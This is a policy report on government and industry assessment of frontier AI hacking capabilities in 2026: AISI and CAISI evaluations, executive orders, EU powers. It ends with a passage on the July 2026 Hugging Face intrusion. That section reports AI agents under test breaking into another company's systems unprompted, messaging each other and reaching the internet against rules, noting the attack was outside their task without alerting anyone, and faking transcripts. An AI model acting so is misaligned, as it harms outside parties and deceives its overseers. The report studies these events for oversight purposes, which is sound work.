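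AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, according to The New York Times, and it published its results six days after the model's announcement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

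These averages hide an odd pattern. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview took in total, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the seven failed runs. A failed attempt by the new model therefore got barely further than an average attempt by the old one. The difference is that some of the new model's attempts went all the way. This matters to an attacker who can simply try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

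$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

On a real network, defenders or defensive software might detect the first failure and shut the attacker out. AISI's range had neither, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but that it was uncertain whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

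As with Log4Shell, the assessors understood the hazard much better than the exposure. They measured what the model could do but not how many networks were weak enough for it to succeed. Mythos Preview was easier to deal with than Log4Shell in one respect, because Anthropic controlled who could use it.

### When the clock started

AISI had the model before it was announced on 7 April, so the six days between announcement and verdict are not the full assessment time. The full time depends on how much earlier AISI got access.

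A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to "both Mythos and Fable" before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then Anthropic had also launched Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, so the minister may have meant those rather than Mythos Preview. A Commons exchange, also on Westminster Brief, is slightly better evidence because a minister there said AISI had engaged with Anthropic on its Mythos model before deployment. Neither minister gave a date. In a January 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government's policy is not to give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing.

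The first signal was whatever Anthropic's own staff saw when they tested the model, on a date the company hasn't made public. The first shared report came when AISI received the model, some time before 7 April. AISI's results of 13 April were the first agreed judgement, in that a government body with relevant expertise had stated what the threat was and how far it went. The assessment may have met the fourteen-day cutoff, but there isn't enough public information to confirm it. Secrecy about a model makes sense before its release, but publishing the date of first access afterwards seems unlikely to cause harm.

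Most of the six parts were in place before the first signal. Routine testing of each leading model provided sensing, AISI's records since 2023 provided data, though these were largely not shared, and the voluntary arrangement with Anthropic gave access. The people had assessed models many times before. Authority was weaker because AISI has no regulatory power, but security experts widely cited its findings. The missing part was a common scale. There is no agreed set of classes, like WHO's for virus variants, for judging how worried a government should be about a model that scores 73 per cent.

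### Why three years of records mattered

A result like 3 out of 10 means little without others to compare it with. AISI had given the easier challenges to earlier models, going back to one from November 2022, and two years before Mythos Preview the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. With these results, AISI could show within days that the new model outperformed its predecessors, and by how much. Otherwise it would have had to test the old models too, and some might no longer have been available.

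AISI's record is several shorter series joined together, because the institute replaced tests as models mastered them, moving from questions typed into a chatbot to capture-the-flag challenges to whole ranges. Its chart of the harder challenges starts only with models from August 2025, and AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens on those challenges but only 2.5 million on the easier ones. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more reliable, because AISI gave both models ten attempts on the same range with the same limit.

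AISI also uses its tests to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with 80 per cent reliability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and that in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9.

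In May AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. It didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The estimates also had very wide margins of error because the models had completed too many of the tasks for the tests to measure their horizons properly.

### The retest in May

AISI published a second assessment of Mythos Preview on 13 May, after Anthropic produced a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the results, in which the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

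The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both versions had a true success rate of about 45 per cent, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because the earlier version had never finished it.

A ten-person team at XBOW, a security company that makes automated hacking tools, independently tested Mythos Preview and also found a major advance. The model missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55 per cent fewer when it could read the source code. But XBOW rated it only fair or mediocre on some tasks that required judgement, and found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well for less money. AISI and XBOW used different tests and roughly agreed, much as laboratories in Gaborone and Johannesburg had confirmed each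 other's Omicron genomes. The AISI and XBOW findings are somewhat less independent than the laboratories' were, because Anthropic supplied the model to both.

The retest also shows that AISI's April verdict was out of date within five weeks. A developer can replace a model with a stronger one under the same name, a difficulty that the other fields mostly don't have. A virus variant, for example, keeps its defining mutations.

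### A harder range, and its short life

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC. The new range had stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find its own.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

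AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. They also cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test those of other companies. The results still led the NCSC to advise organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

AISI's forecast failed because the institute had to guess in the summer how good models would be in the winter, while its own estimates of the trend kept turning out too low. When a model solves a range on every run, the result can show that the model has passed a certain point, but not how far past it or whether the next model is better. If building a range takes five months and the horizon doubles in less than that, AISI needs to start on the next range before it has finished the current one. Its staff and budget may limit the speed of its assessments more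 than access does.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos does sensitive biology and security work that Fable blocks. Fable was released for general use, while only vetted American organisations could use Mythos. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time the company had left AISI out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

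The British government said little in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and had recently tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A week earlier, the company had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision.

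Some Whitehall officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI. In June the administration had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after learning of a way round their safeguards, and Anthropic had withdrawn both models worldwide for several weeks. But Ticong points out that the suspicion doesn't explain why AISI could test Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected American organisations.

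Another possible reason is that Anthropic had paused some outside security testing during the summer, after agents under test at AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the episode. A general pause wouldn't explain why American testers got the new model, though Anthropic might have trusted their precautions more.

Later events make the first explanation more likely. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to the White House's order. That is plausible, but the order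 became public more than three weeks after the model's release, and nobody has shown that there was an earlier private request.

The quoted reason depends on who built the model, so it would apply equally to a harmless one, though a government might reasonably want to examine a powerful hacking tool before any foreign agency does, even an ally's. Testing second also means that AISI misses the period when testing is most useful. It could still find problems after a release, but too late for the developer to strengthen the safeguards before anyone used the model.

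The restriction lasted 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Narayan. The quick reversal suggests that the relationship is fairly resilient, but AISI regained access because a minister lobbied for it, and could lose it again.

### What AISI could do without permission

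*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI cannot legally require companies to share models without new legislation. In August, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

A British law would help less than it might seem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model, the company would probably obey and delay its British launch. A law would be more useful against a developer that avoided testing only because it was inconvenient, but that hasn't been the main problem so far.

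Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. It could help British testing firms grow, for example by setting the standards they must meet to check AI used in critical infrastructure. It could also research ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. These are sensible uses of its staff, but a government would not learn from them what an unreleased model can do.

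AISI can test open-weight models without permission, so they are a partial fallback. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So if every American developer denied AISI access, it could still learn roughly what their models had been able to do about half a year before. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the newest closed models would have a time horizon about 1.8 to 2.8 times longer than the open-weight models. AISI could also test the public versions of closed models like any other customer, but with the safeguards on.

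### The International Network and the EU's panel

Other countries have set up bodies like AISI. The US centre founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024, and the network now has ten members. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has a similar institute but isn't a member.

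Members have run joint tests, which resemble the IAEA's exercises more than its emergency work. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released four months earlier. They checked its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, based on a December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

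This work should eventually make the institutes' results comparable, much as a common case definition would have helped in the Ebola epidemic. But the network has no duty to assess new models and no access of its own to them. When Mythos Preview appeared, eight of the ten members couldn't have tested it, because the American and British governments were the only governments with access.

The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model seems to meet the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more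 than $10^{25}$ calculations. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the model's developer. The Commission can then demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself, including through its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

On paper, this gives the EU the agreed access that AISI lacks. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic apparently gave the EU no access to Mythos Preview in the spring, though OpenAI did approach the EU about early access to a security version of GPT-5.5. The Commission's powers are also weakest for models that a company doesn't offer in Europe, and a British law would have a similar limit.

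Neither the network nor the panel is publicly known to have assessed a new model within days. The panel isn't designed to, since it has no laboratory and its members have other jobs. A prompt alert could still be useful if it led the Commission to request access early. The Commission would then need testers ready to start and a baseline of earlier results, like the one AISI had in April.

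## The US centre for AI testing

A small US centre at NIST has what the European Commission would need for a quick assessment: testers who are ready to start, a baseline of earlier results, and access to leading developers' models before release. That access grew quickly until May 2026. From June, President Trump moved the main decisions to an intelligence agency, and the centre lost its director and reportedly its permission to publish its findings.

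### Three names

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One purpose of its testing agreements became keeping the government informed about international competition in AI.

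On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order led to the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to Marine Corps guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A recent NIST document on "SI-driven uplift" is therefore about ordinary AI models.

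### What the five agreements permit

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the centre access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions. Testers can work in classified environments.

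By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. A tester whose requests keep being refused learns very little about what the model can do. Anyone who later gets round the safeguards can use the model's full abilities, so the government needs to know those abilities in advance.

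The centre also convenes a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. That article describes the taskforce as new, but NIST's announcement describes it as already giving regular feedback. The mix of members makes sense because no single department has all the necessary knowledge. For example, a chemist is needed to judge whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work, and some of the information the chemist needs is secret. TRAINS is the closest American equivalent to the networks that assess viruses or software flaws, though all its members work for one government.

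The centre's testing depends on developers' consent. No federal law requires a developer to sign an agreement, submit a particular model or remove its safeguards, and any improvements a company makes after a test are also voluntary. The government hasn't disclosed the terms of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how easily a company could withdraw. The 2024 agreements also didn't provide for informing the public about the tests, which is one reason the public doesn't know how long most of the 40 evaluations took.

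### Two open-weight models as a timed test

The centre's reports on open-weight models are easier to date. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. But it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the centre must have finished the published version at least 31 days after the release.

Z.ai published its own test results for the model, so the release can count as both the first signal and the first shared report. If the centre's report is the first agreed judgement, it missed the fourteen-day cutoff whichever date is used. The report on another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, may have been faster. The centre tested it in April and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026), so at most 30 days passed between the first test and the report.

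The centre didn't need permission from either Chinese company because both models' files were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It downloaded the files and ran the models on its own cloud servers instead of using the companies' online services, where results might have differed. This also kept its private test questions away from the developers. It checked its setup for GLM-5.2 by reproducing the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks.

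The centre did need permission for the American models in the comparison. The GLM-5.2 report ranks the model against Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the centre tested versions of these with the surrounding safety filters switched off. Ordinary customers can't get such versions. Without its agreements with the American companies, the centre could still have tested GLM-5.2, but it would have known less about how far behind the model was.

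The reports on open-weight models took longer than AISI's six days for Mythos Preview, but AISI had early access. The American centre could start testing GLM-5.2 only once it was available to everyone, including any attackers. A warning three weeks later can still help defenders prepare, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

### From scores to months

To combine results from many tests, the centre borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It then finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the whole table of results. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

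$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. On the scale the centre uses for its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are higher by a factor of

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The centre then converts the gap into time by finding the American model with a similar score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this was GPT-5, then eight months old.

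Results vary widely between tests, which a single number does not show. On graduate-level science questions the two models scored 90 and 96 per cent, while on a test of rewriting programs in another language they scored 44 and 78. The centre estimated DeepSeek's score on the main hacking test from a subset of the tasks. The ranking at the top can also depend on the test. In the July report, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks on Google's Chrome browser (57 per cent against 41) but slightly behind it on capture-the-flag challenges (66 against 71).

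GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI independently put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. The agreement is reassuring, because a centre that reports to the US Commerce Department might be tempted to find that Chinese models lag. The centre had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

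The centre's tests helped check developers' claims. DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models about two months old, while the centre's tests put it level with models about eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test that the centre had built. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, so a government that relied on those benchmarks would probably overestimate these models.

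Safeguards were a weaker point. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step. The centre noted that users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

Before GLM-5.2 appeared, the centre therefore had routine testing, records of earlier models, free access to the files and practised staff, but no scale of severity. A government can see from a six-month lag who is ahead, but a model that far behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The question of who had the authority to judge had become more complicated two weeks before the release.

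### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told the security agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The agencies must consult NIST, among other bodies, but it has no decision-making power.

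Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies. They may also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and help choose those partners. The order explicitly does not require developers to get a licence or other permission before releasing a model.

Counting from the trusted partners' access rather than public release was sensible. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview publicly, so a period that ended with public release might never have started. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut from 90 days in an earlier draft because companies could now take part without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).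 Given how quickly AISI worked on Mythos Preview, thirty days would be enough to repeat existing tests, but probably not to design new ones.

Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to a step-change in hacking ability, not to new version numbers of existing models. The two are hard to tell apart without testing. AISI, for example, found a marked improvement when it tested Mythos Preview a second time, though the model's name had not changed.

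Developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But a developer could still withhold an unreleased model, and the NSA would then have to test the public version with its safeguards on. The Congressional Research Service warned of similar gaps if major developers stayed out, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It also pointed out that files on unreleased models would attract spies.

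Participation may be less voluntary than the text suggests. In the same month, the administration imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Developers now have to consider that a worrying test result could lead the government to act against their products. This might persuade some companies to cooperate early and others to share as little as possible.

The United States can judge models against the threshold, but it has only one level, as the International Health Regulations did when WHO hesitated over Ebola. The threshold is also classified, so hospitals and software companies can't see it or act on it as a warning. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classification keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that Congress won't necessarily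 get even an unclassified summary.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, within the 60 days Trump had allowed. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using the framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and the threshold were classified, and the framework itself was unclassified but not public.

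### Directors, money and publication

The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. In April the White House abruptly asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he took over, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, was in charge when the three new developers signed in May. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over, according to Mullick (2026) in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, and he was still doing both jobs in November.

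The centre's budget was tight throughout. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, its $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. TRAINS helps because other departments pay its members. Partnerships also help, such as the one with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI. The government chose chemistry as the subject of their joint benchmark, and Scale says it has tested about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop, the models often identified a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway.

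The loss of publication is harder to make up for. About a week after Trump signed the order, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials also told the centre to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, and OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, lobbied to preserve the centre's powers.

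The GLM-5.2 report came a month or more after that instruction, so the halt can't have been complete in June. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. Perhaps officials made an exception for the GLM-5.2 report, or the halt took full effect only after mid-July. Clearance could also explain why a report dated 8 July contains a figure from 17 July, though nobody has confirmed this.

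Neither of the White House's replies addressed the halt directly. In June a spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI policy and work closely together. In November the White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to a new coordinating group and to a report on AI's risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

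On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February. Agreed methods could eventually help testers in different countries compare results, but the guidance doesn't assess any particular model.

Secrecy is defensible when a closed model is under test, since publishing its weaknesses before the developer has fixed them could help attackers. The argument is much weaker for open-weight models. Attackers can test those themselves, so secrecy mostly keeps the results from defenders and other members of the International Network.

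Two former officials told AP that the White House had also recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Testers who answer to an office that also promotes American AI would face much the same pressure as WHO's leaders did over Ebola.

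### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Its three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, research and engineering at the Pentagon, and the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

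The White House has released few details. According to press reports of the charter, summarised by Hindustan Times, the Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services, as well as biosecurity. It is also to consider civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so the deadline is 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

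The Force can't assess a model itself. Nothing in the reported charter gives it testers, computers or access to unreleased systems, and its leaders have other full-time jobs. It could ask the NSA or CAISSI for an assessment, and Clayton's position would probably ensure a prompt answer. The Force does add the authority to convene, which the centre lacked. Its report will cover AI's risks in general, and four months would be far too long to wait for an assessment of one new model.

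It may not last either. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which also had no law behind it, lasted less than three years.

The role of government testing is also less clear than it was in May. On the day Trump ordered the change of terminology, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies will use internal controls and independent external auditors. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked AP what government testing is for if the largest developers hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit what its evaluators see or stop using them. It can also refuse government testing, but that is more awkward for a company that wants federal contracts.

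The charter item that may do most to speed up assessment is the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. The five agreements give the centre access to models, but their public descriptions mention no duty to report problems. Without such a duty, the developer decides when to share the first report.

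## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an investigation without a standing team

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing website. Nobody had told them to. This was a control incident, an event in which an AI agent, acting on its own, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to find out that its agents were responsible, and outside investigators published an account 37 days after that.

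### Two companies, each with half the evidence

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on the 16th in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then, the company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and could say that an autonomous agent system had run it from beginning to end, but it didn't know whose system it was. It guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight one.

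On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its internal network on 19 July, and at first nothing connected the alarm with Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July, with a supportive statement from Hugging Face's chief executive.

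The two security teams matched their evidence in about a day once they were looking for the same thing. They might have made the link sooner if the server name had reached someone at OpenAI who recognised it, though it isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet, neither of which it was supposed to do. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged traffic from a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July another alarm led to the discovery of a serious compromise, so OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the 5 July response didn't grasp the significance of the agents'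 communication. Warnings about Ebola in 2014 had similarly failed either to reach WHO's senior leaders or to register with them.

The agents had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI told that company on 6 July, only a day after the alarm. Coordinated disclosure is an established practice, and staff at both companies knew what to do. No comparable practice existed for reporting that AI agents had found the flaw and used it without permission.

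The first signal was the observation in late May, the first shared report was Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, and the first agreed judgement was the announcement of 21 July, about eight weeks after the signal. The judgement took ten days from the first day of the attack, within the fourteen-day cutoff. The ten-day figure measures how fast the companies explained an attack that was already visible, but it leaves out the weeks in which OpenAI could have prevented it. The company responsible and its victim made the judgement themselves, since no public body had the job of making one. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have taken the case, but it had lost its members in January 2025.

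Two of the six parts were in place. There was sensing, though OpenAI hadn't designed its monitoring to follow what agents were trying to do, and there were skilled people inside and outside both companies. But the companies had no shared data on such incidents, no outsider had an agreement for access, nobody had authority to judge, and there was no common scale.

Access to tools was also a problem. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The outside investigators ran into the same filters two weeks later, and OpenAI had to switch them off. A list of approved investigators drawn up in advance would probably have prevented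 both delays.

### What METR had asked for

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had published its view of how to investigate a control incident by the time it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR's May 2026 report on four developers had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

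METR wanted an investigation to establish what happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also wanted investigators to find out why, by looking for training runs that had reinforced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote), interview staff and search the training data. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

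### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI and METR agreed terms for a narrow inquiry on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work in unusual detail. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

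The team was supposed to visit only once, but OpenAI invited it back twice because the evidence the company had supplied turned out to be incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How complete the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30 per cent of relevant activity, by OpenAI's estimate |
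| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The vast majority of relevant activity |

The investigators found the gap by drawing a random sample from a nearly complete copy of the messages that agents had left for one another, then looking for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit they identified 15 messages about the attack and found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and got a similar result. On the third visit, the investigators concluded from a new sample of 100 messages that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Many of the transcripts had small gaps, so they covered only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

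The extra data also corrected mistakes. On the third visit, the investigators learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase, which appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work. They also learned that agents had faked parts of some transcripts. If METR had published its first draft, dated 1 August, the report would have come out 12 days after OpenAI made the link, but it would have drawn no confident conclusions.

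The team submitted its final draft on 19 August. OpenAI returned redactions and comments the next day and again on the 24th, and both organisations published their reports on the 26th. It took ten days after the last visit to write, clear and publish the team's report.

### What the investigators could check

The investigators could check what the agents did, in what order, and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but none tried to alert a human.

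Three people couldn't read the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A single million is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take

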